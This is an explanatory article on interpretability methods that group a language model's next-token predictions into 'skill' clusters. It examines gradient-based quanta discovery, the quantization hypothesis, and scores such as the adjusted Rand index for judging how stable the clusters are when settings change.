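# How stable are the skill clusters found in language models?

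## Clustering a language model's predictions into skills

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. During training it learns many skills that nobody programmed into it, such as closing brackets, continuing numbered lists and completing stock phrases. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks work inside, would like an inventory of these skills. They can write a list by hand and test the model on each item, but the list will include only the skills they thought of. Alternatively, they can collect thousands of the model's predictions, measure something about how the network arrived at each one, and use an algorithm to group predictions with similar measurements. Each group is a candidate skill, and someone reads the predictions in it to work out what they have in common.

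The researcher has to choose how many groups to ask for, what to measure, which parts of the network to include, the random seed, and which model to study. For most of these choices, several settings are equally defensible. If two teams run the same procedure on the same model, but one asks for 400 groups and the other for 500, and they get different lists of skills, it is unclear which list describes the model's skills.

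*Stability* is the degree to which the same clusters return when one choice in the procedure changes and the rest stay the same. If the longer list of skills only divides some skills in the shorter list into finer ones, the difference may be harmless. But if predictions that are grouped together in one list are scattered across the other, a reader has little reason to take either list as a description of the model rather than of the settings.

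### Samples, losses and gradients

The algorithm sorts *samples*. A sample is one next-token prediction, made up of a token and the text before it. A token is the chunk of text that the model reads or writes at a time, usually a short word or part of a longer one. A document of 500 tokens therefore yields roughly 500 samples. Neighboring samples can require quite different abilities. For example, the model may need arithmetic to predict one token and then only have to predict a full stop.

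For each sample, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *loss* on the sample is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), 0.9 gives 0.11, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The *gradient* of the loss on a sample lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training uses the average gradient over many samples to improve the model. Researchers who look for skills keep the gradients separate, because a single sample's gradient carries some information about which parameters matter for that sample.

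Clustering means dividing objects into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. A *skill cluster* is a group of samples that an algorithm puts together because the model appears to handle them in a similar way. Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user requests, even if the data contain none. They would divide a perfectly even cloud of points into 400 clusters if the user requested 400, so a cluster alone doesn't show that the model handles its samples similarly.

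### The quantization hypothesis

Most later work refers back to a method that grew out of a theory about why language models improve with size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to reconcile two observations. The average loss of language models falls along a smooth power law as developers add parameters or data, yet particular abilities often seem to appear abruptly between one model size and the next.

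Their *quantization hypothesis* starts from the conjecture that many prediction problems break down into a countable set of indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call *quanta*. A model has either learned a given quantum or it has not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has. They add that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so that well-trained networks learn them in order of usefulness and a larger network simply gets further down the same list. They also suppose that the frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum helps on a randomly chosen sample with probability

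$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The smooth curve then follows in a few lines. Say that learning a quantum lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the samples that need it. A model with the first $n$ quanta has loss $a$ on the samples those quanta cover and $b$ on the rest, so its average loss is

$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k > n} b\,p_k \;\approx\; a + c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

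with a constant $c$ that depends on $a$, $b$ and $\alpha$. Each quantum arrives in a jump, and the average over a great many small jumps looks like a power law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls with size at the same exponent $\alpha$.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem whose quanta they had built in. It has 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, the network must determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of a string of 100, contains an odd or even number of ones. Extra bits in the input indicate which subtask applies. As the theory predicts, when small networks were trained on this mixture, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each subtask, while the overall loss declined smoothly.

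That is a proof of concept for data with the right structure, but it is unclear whether natural language has that structure. The same researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that *everything* a model learns is discrete, and they allow that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. If they are right that everything is discrete, understanding a network would reduce to enumerating its quanta, which presupposes that there is one correct enumeration.

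### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

To look for quanta in a real language model, Michaud and colleagues devised *Quanta Discovery from Gradients* (QDG). They reasoned that if a network uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients of both should be sizable and similar within that module and close to zero in modules it doesn't use. If the network uses different modules, the two gradients should barely overlap. QDG therefore treats similar gradients as a proxy for similar mechanisms, though Michaud and colleagues call this proxy crude. The procedure has five steps.

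1. For each sample $i$, with context $x_i$ and next token $y_i$, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, $g_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$, and write it out as one long vector.
2. Divide each gradient by its own length, $\hat g_i = g_i / \lVert g_i \rVert$. Only the direction is left. A sample that the model finds slightly harder, and that therefore has a longer gradient, gets no extra influence.
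3. For each pair of samples, take the dot product $C_{ij} = \hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j$. This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, −1 when they are opposed.
4. Convert each cosine into an *angular similarity*, $\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \arccos(C_{ij})/\pi$, which always lies between 0 and 1.
5. Hand the table of similarities to a spectral clustering algorithm, together with the number of clusters wanted.

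A made-up network with three parameters illustrates the first four steps. Its first two parameters form one module and the third forms another. Sample A has the gradient (3, 4, 0) and sample B has (6, 8, 0). Normalization makes these gradients identical, so their cosine and angular similarity are both 1. Sample C, with the gradient (0, 0, 5), relies on the other module. Its cosine with A is 0, which converts to an angular similarity of 0.5. In QDG, then, two samples whose gradients don't overlap score 0.5, and a score of 0 would mean that their gradients point in opposite directions.

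Spectral clustering treats the table as a network in which every pair of samples is joined by a link as strong as their similarity. It tries to divide the network into pieces while cutting as little link strength as possible relative to the size of the pieces. Finding the best division would take far too long, so the algorithm solves an easier problem. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the link strengths and uses their entries as new coordinates for the samples. In the standard version, if 400 clusters are requested, each sample gets 400 coordinates in place of the millions of entries in its gradient, and samples from the same tightly linked piece land close together.

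A simpler algorithm, k-means, then assigns the labels. It places 400 centers among the samples, assigns each sample to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The centers start at random positions, which is one of several sources of randomness in the method. The requested number of clusters sets both the number of centers and the number of coordinates, so a run with 401 clusters works in a slightly different space from a run with 400. The algorithm is not guaranteed to keep 399 of the old clusters and split the remaining one.

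### The original run

In 2023 Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest model they had in the Pythia suite, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The model has 19 million parameters, not counting the tables that translate tokens into vectors and back. They chose it because QDG requires so much computation. For 10,000 samples, it needs a table of 100 million similarities, and each entry compares two vectors with millions of components. Even for this model, the table took a few hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-center graphics processor, and they computed one only a handful of times. Evidence on the stability of QDG is thin partly because every change to the model, the samples or the set of parameters included requires computing a new table.

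The 10,000 samples came from the test portion of the Pile, and the researchers kept only those on which the model had a loss below 0.1 nats, which means that it gave the correct token a probability above 90 percent. One reason for this filter is that if the model cannot predict a token, it has no mechanism for predicting it that a cluster could reflect. The filter also means that QDG in this form lists the skills behind a small model's easiest successes. The researchers' analysis of the Pythia models found that such near-zero losses are the most common kind but contribute very little to the average loss, which comes mostly from much harder tokens.

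A second filter removed simple copying. Language models are good at repeating the continuation of a phrase that appeared earlier, a behavior that researchers call induction. Michaud and colleagues dropped every sample in which the correct token, along with the two tokens before it, had already occurred in the context. They did this partly because such samples are very common and might crowd out other skills. In early experiments, QDG also had trouble putting them into the same cluster. Induction is about the best-documented mechanism in small language models, so it ought to be the behavior most likely to show up as a single quantum. QDG's trouble with it suggests that one mechanism can produce rather different gradients on different samples, presumably because the copied tokens differ. The procedure could then split a skill into several clusters or miss it entirely.

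Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters formed from these samples were coherent. The clustering used gradients from the attention layers and the multilayer perceptrons, the two main kinds of layer in such a model. In one cluster, the model continues a numerical sequence. The correct tokens are different numbers each time, so the samples share a rule rather than an answer. In another, the model predicts a line break in text with a limited line length, and the useful clue is the length of the current line so far.

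Few clusters are this abstract. Most QDG clusters consist of samples with the same correct token, so a skeptic can object that the algorithm has merely sorted the samples by their answers, which does not require gradients. Michaud and colleagues reply that in the clusters of this kind that they read, the token usually followed for one coherent reason. This is plausible, but it rests on their own reading, without a count or a comparison with groups formed some other way. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the check because the 2023 paper does not give the full set of clusters, as Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Spectroscopy*.

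Michaud and colleagues also applied the method to a second model, TinyStories-33M, which was trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contains the word "time" after "Once upon a". Another contains the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day", and a third contains samples in which the model has to name an object mentioned earlier in the story. For this model, the researchers relaxed the loss filter to one bit, which admitted any correct token with a probability above one half. They kept the number of clusters at 400, a setting they chose. A small model of children's stories and a model of the whole Pile are unlikely to have the same number of skills at the same level of detail.

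The best evidence that gradients reflect which skill a sample uses comes from the artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each sample's true subtask is known there, so the samples could be ordered by subtask instead of by cluster. Pairs from the same subtask had, on average, more similar gradients than pairs from different subtasks. But the problem was built so that every sample belongs to exactly one subtask.

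### One cluster per sample

Michaud and colleagues call a sample *monogenic* if its prediction depends on a single quantum and *polygenic* if it depends on several, borrowing the terms geneticists use for traits that depend on one gene or many. QDG gives each sample exactly one label, so it treats all samples as monogenic, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". The derivation of the power law above relies on the same simplification, because the average loss can be written as a sum over quanta weighted by their frequencies only if each sample needs at most one quantum.

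Their own measurements are evidence against it. They recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters and looked at how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, as expected if the model had learned a single quantum there. More typically it dropped at several sizes. If the hypothesis is right, most tokens in natural text are therefore polygenic, to varying degrees.

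A gradual fall in loss could mean that a token draws on a dozen quanta, but it fits equally well with a model that has no quanta and just gets better. The distinction between monogenic and polygenic samples therefore assumes the hypothesis and cannot test it. Michaud and colleagues concede that some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run per model size.

The loss filter was partly an attempt to get around this problem, based on the intuition that samples with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic. That may well be true of "Once upon a time", but it is less obvious for a sample such as "In 2019 she was 34, and in 2020 she was", where a model may give "35" a very high probability and still rely on both counting up and tracking how age changes with the year.

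Suppose a sample D in the three-parameter network has the gradient (3, 4, 5), so that both modules contribute equally. Its gradient is at 45 degrees to those of A and C, giving an angular similarity of 0.75 to each. The algorithm must assign D to one cluster, and because the two are tied, a small change can decide which, such as a few more samples on one side or different starting positions for the centers. Polygenic samples like D are therefore natural candidates to switch clusters between runs. The sentence about the woman's age could be grouped with the number sequences in one run and with statements about people's ages in the next. Neither grouping would be wrong, but each would reflect only one of the skills the sentence needs. So if most samples are polygenic, requiring one label per sample can make two lists of skills differ a good deal even when both describe the model correctly.

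### Other things to cluster

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) clusters samples by their loss curves rather than by the gradient at the end of training, assuming that samples whose loss falls at the same moments in training depend on the same newly learned ability. It also splits each curve into contributions from different directions in parameter space and clusters each direction separately, so one sample can belong to several clusters. In a model that learns to add three-digit numbers, clustering whole loss curves groups samples by digit position, while clustering the split curves also reveals the skill of carrying. This is fairly direct evidence that giving each sample a single label can hide a skill.

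Other researchers cluster activations, the intermediate values a network computes while making a prediction. In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues used this approach to find 1,000 groups in BERT, an older language model from Google. Gordon and colleagues instead use susceptibilities, which estimate how each component of the model responds when one sample gets slightly more weight in the data. From 780,000 samples, they obtain 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a smaller relative of the model that QDG started from. Their algorithm, like QDG, puts each sample in at most one cluster, and they note that a token explained by several patterns may end up in the cluster for only one of them.

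Researchers have also used gradient clustering beyond its original purpose. According to Gordon and colleagues, Marks and co-workers started from clusters found with the 2023 technique and searched for the circuits, the small internal mechanisms, that produce the behavior in each. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) applies gradient clustering to training data that mix several unlabeled ways of solving a problem. It clusters whole training examples rather than single tokens, and first shortens each gradient with a random projection. Both uses build on the clusters, so the quality of the clusters matters. For example, a circuit found for a cluster explains a behavior of the model only to the extent that the cluster corresponds to a real behavior.

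### How to compare two clusterings

Gordon and colleagues report that their results are robust to reasonable variations in the settings, although they add that different settings could move the boundaries between clusters. Measuring how robust the results are, and how far the boundaries move, requires a score for the agreement between two clusterings of the same samples.

Cluster labels can't be compared directly between runs because the numbering is arbitrary. Cluster 17 in one run may be cluster 212 in the next. The usual solution is to check whether each pair of samples is in the same cluster, which works for any clustering, regardless of its labels or number of clusters.

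Simply counting the pairs on which two clusterings agree does not work well, though. Take 10,000 samples in 400 equal clusters of 25. Out of some 50 million pairs, only 120,000 sit together, about a quarter of one percent. Two clusterings of this shape that had nothing to do with each other would still agree on more than 99 percent of all pairs, since nearly every pair is apart in both. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) corrects for this. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that sit together in the first clustering, $Q$ the number that sit together in the second, $S$ the number that sit together in both, and $N$ the number of all pairs. If one shuffled the samples at random and kept the cluster sizes, one would expect $E = PQ/N$ pairs to sit together in both. Then

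$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q) - E}.$$

Identical clusterings have $S = P = Q$ and score 1. Unrelated clusterings have $S$ close to $E$ and score about 0. A negative score means the two clusterings share fewer pairs than expected by chance.

An example with twelve samples shows how the index behaves. The original clustering has three clusters of four: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9, 10, 11, 12}. Each contains six pairs, so $P = 18$, out of $N = 66$ pairs in all. We can compare this with two other ways to divide the same samples. The first splits every original cluster in half, which gives {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on. The second has four clusters of three, each with one sample from every original cluster: {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10}, {3, 7, 11} and {4, 8, 12}.

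| | Each cluster cut in half | One sample from every cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs together in the original, $P$ | 18 | 18 |
| Pairs together in the new clustering, $Q$ | 6 | 12 |
| Pairs together in both, $S$ | 6 | 0 |
| Expected by chance, $E$ | 1.64 | 3.27 |
| ARI | 0.42 | −0.28 |
| Containment score | 1 | 0 |

The negative value is appropriate because the second division separates every pair that the original put together. The 0.42 is harder to interpret, because halving the clusters contradicts nothing in the original. The two clusterings are *nested*, meaning that every cluster of the finer one lies wholly inside one cluster of the coarser one, and they differ only in *granularity*, or how finely they divide the samples. The index is still well below 1. It cannot reach 1 when two clusterings put different numbers of pairs together, because $S$ cannot exceed the smaller of $P$ and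 $Q$, while the denominator uses their average.

Subdividing clusters lowers the ARI even with more samples. If 100 equal clusters of 100 samples each split evenly into four, the resulting 400 clusters of 25 have an ARI of about 0.39 with the original 100. Someone who got 0.39 when comparing a QDG run at 100 clusters with a run at 400 might conclude that the runs had found mostly different skills, even if the second had only subdivided the clusters from the first.

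The *containment score*, in the last row of the table, is the share of pairs together in the finer clustering that are also together in the coarser one, or $S/Q$ here. It distinguishes the two situations, since it is 1 for the halved clusters and 0 for the crossed ones. In the atlas comparison from the beginning, a score of 1 means that no province straddles a border.

Containment should not be reported alone. Its chance level is $P/N$, the share of all pairs that the coarser clustering puts together, which is 0.27 for the twelve samples and about 0.01 for 100 equal clusters of 100. If the coarser clustering puts half of all samples in one cluster, a random finer clustering scores about a quarter, and if it puts all samples in one cluster, every finer clustering scores 1. Large clusters also dominate both containment and the ARI, because a cluster of 100 samples contains 4,950 pairs and a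 cluster of 10 only 45. A common alternative, *adjusted mutual information*, measures how much knowing a sample's cluster in one clustering reduces uncertainty about its cluster in the other. It corrects for chance so that, as with the ARI, identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

All of these scores compare clusterings of the same samples. Two QDG runs that draw different tokens from the Pile have no pairs of samples in common to compare. Because the loss filter depends on the model, it will keep different samples for two models even when they are given the same text, so comparing the models requires first choosing a set of samples that both predict well.

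## How the number of clusters changes the result

That difficulty doesn't arise when only the number of clusters changes, because the samples and the table of their similarities stay the same. The number also takes the least computation to vary. QDG's table takes hours to compute, but it doesn't depend on the number of clusters requested, so a researcher can keep it and rerun only the final clustering step. How the clusters change depends on whether the data contain a definite number of groups and, if they do, whether the researcher requests fewer or more clusters than that.

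### Too few clusters and too many

Suppose the samples form five tight groups and the researcher asks for three clusters. For at least one spectral method, theory shows that whole groups merge and none is split. *Selecting the Number of Communities for Weighted Degree-Corrected Stochastic Block Models* (2024) calls this the nonsplitting property. *Optimal Estimation of the Number of Communities* (2020) proves it for SCORE, a method that corrects for some members of a network having many more links than others. The result holds with high probability for random networks in which every member belongs to exactly one group, so it is at best a guide to what QDG does with polygenic samples.

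Even where the property holds, the clusters from two runs that are both set to return too few need not be nested. For example, if the true groups are A, B, C, D and E, a run with two clusters might return {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and a run with three might return {A, D}, {B, C} and {E}. Neither run splits a true group, but {A, D} combines groups that the first run put in separate clusters.

If the researcher asks for eight clusters instead, the first five coordinates already separate the groups, and the other three can only describe differences inside them. The extra cuts fall where a group's internal links are weakest, which may be a real subdivision. But if the group is uniform, many cuts are about equally good, and noise in the similarities or the random starting positions of the centers determine which one the algorithm returns. The output looks much the same whether the researcher asks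 for too few clusters, which hides some real boundaries, or too many, which adds arbitrary ones.

### Rules for choosing a number

The usual rule for spectral clustering looks for a gap in the eigenvalues of the matrix derived from the link strengths, the graph Laplacian. If the samples fall into $k$ groups with no links between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. Weak links between the groups raise these eigenvalues a little, but the next one remains much larger. With the eigenvalues in ascending order, the *eigengap* rule therefore picks the number

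$$K = \arg\max_i \,\lvert \lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i \rvert .$$

*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) illustrates the rule on samples from four bell-shaped distributions. When the distributions are well separated, there is a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue. The gap shrinks as they widen and overlap, and it is gone in the last example, where even a person looking at the histogram could not say confidently how many groups there are.

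The tutorial lists several alternatives that work with any clustering algorithm. The gap statistic compares how compact the clusters are with how compact they would be in data without groups. Stability methods cluster perturbed versions of the data and choose the number of clusters for which the results agree most. All these methods assume that one number suits the whole dataset, and the quantization hypothesis gives two reasons to doubt this for skills.

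Suppose a model has 1,000 quanta whose frequencies follow a power law with the exponent that Michaud and colleagues expect, about −1.08, and that every sample needs just one quantum. Among 10,000 samples, the most common quantum would then account for about 1,700, the tenth for 140, the hundredth for 12 and the thousandth for one. The sizes don't drop suddenly at any rank. Asking for 50 clusters might suit the common quanta but would lump hundreds of rare ones together, while asking for 1,000 would probably split the common ones.

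The eigenvalues would have no useful gap either, because QDG links every pair of samples, and even two samples with unrelated gradients have a similarity of 0.5. In the easy case of 400 equal groups of 25, with a similarity of 0.6 inside each group (a cosine of about 0.31), each sample has a total link strength of about 5,000, of which less than 15 is within its group. The first eigenvalue is 0, the next 399 are about 0.9996, and the rest are about 1.0001. By far the largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the rule as written would give a single cluster. A researcher who ignored that gap could still find the small step after the 400th eigenvalue. But a group's eigenvalue is below the rest by an amount roughly proportional to the group's size, so if group sizes followed a power law, the eigenvalues would rise gradually instead of in a step. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale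 Data* (2019) criticizes the eigengap more generally, because it works mainly for well-separated groups and fails when the data have structure at several scales.

Small groups are hard to find even when the number of groups is known. *A Simple Spectral Algorithm for Recovering Planted Partitions* (2015) reports that, in random networks with planted groups, researchers generally take a group size on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ as the limit for efficient algorithms, where $n$ is the total number of members. For 10,000 samples, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, and only 13 of the 1,000 quanta in the example would have at least that many. The limit leaves out constants, and gradient similarities may be less noisy than random links, so 100 isn't a hard threshold for QDG. Still, dividing 10,000 samples into 400 clusters gives an average of only 25 per cluster. *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic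 Block Model* (2022) attributes part of the difficulty to looking for all groups at once, which makes small groups easy to confuse with noisy links.

The second reason is that some samples are polygenic, meaning they draw on more than one skill. A sample that draws on two skills has links to both groups, and enough such samples close the gap between them. Polygenic samples also make it unclear whether the number of clusters should match the number of skills or the number of combinations of skills. Ten skills can occur alone or in 45 different pairs. If samples with the same combination have similar gradients, the data could contain 55 tight groups, and a perfect rule for choosing the number of clusters would return 55 for a model with ten skills.

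### The slope across many numbers

Michaud and colleagues used 400 clusters for the examples they show, but they saw no prior reason to prefer any number. To study how often a model uses each quantum, they repeated the clustering with many numbers of clusters. For each run, they sorted the clusters from largest to smallest and plotted size against rank on logarithmic axes. On this *rank-frequency* plot, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

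The curve from a single run sags in places instead of following a straight line, and it drops steeply near the last rank because a run with 200 clusters, for example, has no cluster of rank 201. But the curves from different runs share an outer edge, or *envelope*, and the researchers measured the slope of this edge instead of choosing one curve. The slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. Only runs with at least 1,000 clusters reach rank 1,000, so part of this range comes from runs with ten or fewer samples per cluster on average.

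The expected slope comes from a separate measurement of how average loss falls with model size, which gives an exponent of 0.083 for the first six Pythia models. Michaud and colleagues left out the seventh because it departs from the trend. Under the quantization hypothesis, the frequencies of the quanta should have an exponent of −1.083. The measured slope differs from this by 0.16, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of the method at 0.2 or more. They call the result encouraging and the agreement very rough.

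The agreement between the two slopes is rougher than it looks, because the scaling exponent is the slope's distance from −1. The clusters imply an exponent of 0.24, almost three times the measured 0.083. Halving the part of the loss that can still fall takes about 4,200 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.083, but 18 times as many with 0.24. An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope covers both exponents, so the measurement hardly confirms the theory.

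### Two checks with a known answer

Michaud and colleagues tested the method on two problems where they knew the true frequencies. The first was the artificial problem with 500 parity subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with exponent −1.4. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, drew 10,000 samples on which it had nearly zero loss, computed gradients for all parameters, and ran QDG as they had for the language model. The envelope had a slope of about −1.1.

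This error of 0.3 occurred even though each sample belongs to exactly one subtask, which favors the method. One likely cause is that spectral clustering penalizes cuts that produce very small clusters. The most common subtask supplies about 3,450 of the 10,000 samples, and the hundredth most common supplies only five or six. If the algorithm splits the largest subtasks and merges the smallest, the cluster sizes become more even and the slope flattens.

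On the parity problem, the measured slope was too shallow, whereas the language model's measured slope was already steeper than predicted. If QDG flattened the language model's curve by the same amount, the true slope would be around −1.5, much further from the predicted −1.08. The two networks are too different to apply this correction literally, but it shows that correcting for the bias could worsen the agreement with the theory.

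The second check replaced the network with a toy model of its gradients. The toy model has 1,000 subtasks, and the $i$-th contains $1000/i^{\alpha}$ points, rounded down, where $\alpha$ is the exponent of the subtask sizes, not of the loss. Each subtask has a random center in a space of $d$ dimensions, and its points scatter around that center with noise of strength $\sigma$. The similarity of two points is one plus the cosine of the angle between them. Michaud and colleagues first fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and tried $d$ = 30, 100 and 1,000; $\sigma$ = 0, 0.5 and 2; and 100, 200 and 500 clusters.

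All three settings change the shape of the curve. With noise of 2, two points from the same subtask have an average cosine of only 0.2. In 1,000 dimensions, this is still easy to distinguish from chance, because cosines between unrelated points vary by only about 0.03 around zero. In 30 dimensions they vary by about 0.18, so many unrelated points look as similar as related ones. Using 1,000 dimensions and noise of 2 matched the language model best, and with 200 clusters it reproduced both the sag and the sharp drop in the curve.

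The slope of any single curve depended on the number of clusters and on the range of ranks used for the fit, while the slope of the envelope was fairly constant over a wide range. The researchers kept the best-matching dimension and noise and varied the true exponent $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. The envelope's slope clearly followed $\alpha$, with errors of about 0.2, which they used as their uncertainty estimate. Because every version of the toy model contains discrete groups, this test shows how well the envelope measures a power law among groups that exist, but not what envelope would appear if there were none.

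Recovering the right slope is also a much weaker result than recovering the right members. If you randomly shuffle the samples in any clustering among its clusters, keeping the cluster sizes fixed, the rank-frequency curve doesn't change, but the ARI with the original clustering falls to about zero.

The slope can't identify the right number of clusters either. Suppose the cluster of rank $k$ has $c\,k^{-\beta}$ samples and every cluster splits into equal halves. The halves of cluster $k$ take ranks $2k-1$ and $2k$, so at the new rank $r = 2k$ the size is

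$$\tfrac{c}{2}\left(\tfrac{r}{2}\right)^{-\beta} = 2^{\beta-1}\,c\,r^{-\beta}.$$

The exponent is the same as before, and with $\beta = 1.08$ the whole line moves up by only 6 percent. Clusterings with quite different numbers of clusters can therefore lie along almost the same line. This may be why the envelope is so steady, and it means a steady envelope is not evidence for any particular list of skills. On the parity problem, Michaud and colleagues could have compared the members of each cluster directly with the true subtasks, but they report only the average similarities and the slope.

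### Algorithms that set their own number

Some algorithms determine the number of clusters instead of taking it as an input. Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster their loss curves with HDBSCAN, which groups samples that lie densely together. They chose it because it can leave outliers unassigned and find clusters of different densities.

HDBSCAN first estimates the density around each sample from the distance to one of its nearest neighbors, say the tenth. It then links the samples into a tree, treating samples in sparse regions as further apart than they are. Removing the links from longest to shortest breaks the data into smaller and smaller pieces. A break counts as a split into two clusters only if both pieces reach a minimum size. Otherwise, the smaller piece drops out and the larger one continues as the same cluster. The algorithm keeps the clusters in this hierarchy that persist over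 the widest range of densities and labels the remaining samples as noise.

The minimum cluster size now largely controls how finely the samples are divided, as the number of clusters did before. If the minimum is 20, a skill that appears in 12 samples can't form a cluster, however distinctive it is. Lowering the minimum to 5 means that it can, but also that many accidental clumps can. The choice of neighbor used to estimate density also affects the result, because using a more distant one smooths over small dense spots.

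Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster each direction in parameter space separately, so the number of directions is another setting that can change the result. At each saved checkpoint, they add a fixed number of directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and later drop those along which the loss rises over training. Using more checkpoints or more directions per checkpoint means more separate clusterings and more chances to find a cluster. Dictionary size is a comparable setting in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary.

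The 510 susceptibility clusters in Pythia-14M come from an algorithm based on *conductance*. For a group of samples $S$ in a network of weighted links, with $\bar S$ denoting all other samples, Gordon and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S, \bar S)}{\min(\text{vol}(S), \text{vol}(\bar S))},$$

where $w(S, \bar S)$ is the total weight of the links that lead out of the group and $\text{vol}(S)$ adds up the link weights of all its members. If the members have a combined link weight of 100 and 20 of it leads outside, the conductance is 0.2. Low values mean a well-separated group. In the earlier example with 400 equal groups, QDG's table would give each group a conductance of 0.997, because nearly all of its link strength goes to unrelated samples. Gordon and colleagues avoid this by linking each sample only to its neighbors. Their procedure has six steps.

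1. Rescale the table of susceptibilities, which has one row per sample and one column per attention head. Each column gets a mean of zero and a variance of one, and then each row gets a mean of zero.
2. Link every sample to its 45 nearest neighbors. The weight of a link is $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma_x\sigma_y)$, where $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its 45th neighbor. The scale thus adapts to how crowded each region is.
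3. Pick a random starting sample from those not yet visited. Imagine a walker who moves along the links and, at each step, has a 0.1 percent chance of jumping back to the start. Score each sample by how often the walker is there. With the chosen precision, roughly 10,000 samples get a score above zero.
4. Sort these samples by score. Among the groups made up of the top two, the top three and so on, take the one with the lowest conductance.
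5. If this group includes more than 99 percent of the scored samples, the start lies in the dense main body of the data. Discard all the scored samples as possible starting points. If the group has fewer than 20 samples, discard only the start, as an isolated point. Otherwise, record the group as a cluster and mark its samples as visited.
6. Return to step 3 until less than 0.1 percent of the samples remain unvisited.

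The algorithm looks for one cluster at a time. The early rounds mostly clear away the main body so that later rounds can find the smaller structures around it. Searching this way still requires a choice of granularity. A cluster can't be smaller than the minimum of 20 or larger than the set of scored samples. Examples in the paper range from 60 samples, for dashes used as separators, to 7,071, for prepositions. A pattern that covered 50,000 of the 780,000 samples could not come out as one cluster. The algorithm would either break it up or discard it as main body, depending on the pattern's internal structure.

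Linking each sample to 45 neighbors affects small groups most. In a group of 20, each sample has only 19 others to link to, so at least 26 of its links lead outside the group, however distinctive the group is. The formula reduces this effect by giving distant neighbors less weight. With 15 neighbors, the same group could have no outgoing links. The published steps also set no upper limit on conductance, so a group can count as a cluster because it is the best-separated one around its starting sample, even if it is poorly separated.

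Gordon and colleagues say their clusters depend on several settings, including the number of neighbors and a conductance threshold. They claim the clusters are robust but give no range of settings over which this holds and no score for how closely the results agree. It would be useful to know, for instance, how many of the 510 clusters reappear with 30 neighbors or with 60.

Discarding the main body has an advantage for polygenic samples, which mix many patterns. They may well end up there without a label, whereas QDG has to assign each of them to a cluster. But unlabeled samples complicate comparisons between runs. If two runs each leave most samples unlabeled and a researcher counts these as one large cluster, the unlabeled samples can make up most of the pairs and raise the ARI even when the real clusters disagree. If the researcher leaves them out, the score covers only samples that were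 easy to place in both runs. A comparison should therefore also report how many samples received a label in both runs.

### Agreement at different numbers of clusters

If runs with many clusters agree less than runs with few, that suggests a limit to how many clusters the data support. Two studies measured how agreement changes with the number of clusters, though not for skill clusters, and their results seem to conflict.

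*Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) examines why language models predict human reading times so well. To find groups of words with related meanings, Nair and Oh applied k-means to the vectors that represent the tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. They used six numbers of clusters from 20 to 1,000, repeated each clustering five times, and computed the ARI for every pair of runs with the same number of clusters. The ARI fell as the number of clusters rose but stayed far above zero. With 80 clusters, many groups were easy to recognize, such as body parts, family members and expressions of time.

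The fit to reading times barely varied across the five runs with 80 clusters, the only setting for which results are reported separately for each run. A clustering can therefore be good enough for a task that needs roughly similar words grouped together, even when the membership of individual clusters changes between runs. An inventory of skills needs more stable clusters, because the individual clusters are the result.

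Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, clustered 30,000 biographies of Twitter users with an interest in politics. They used a small language model to turn each biography into a vector of 384 numbers, then fitted mixtures of 1 to 20 bell-shaped distributions to these vectors. At each number of clusters, they repeated the fit 100 times with a random 80 percent of the vector entries, 100 times with 80 percent of the biographies, and 100 times with a different random seed. Agreement with the original clustering, measured by adjusted mutual information, stayed fairly level across the numbers of clusters in all three tests and hardly fluctuated above ten. No number was clearly unsuitable by this measure, so stability gave little basis for choosing one.

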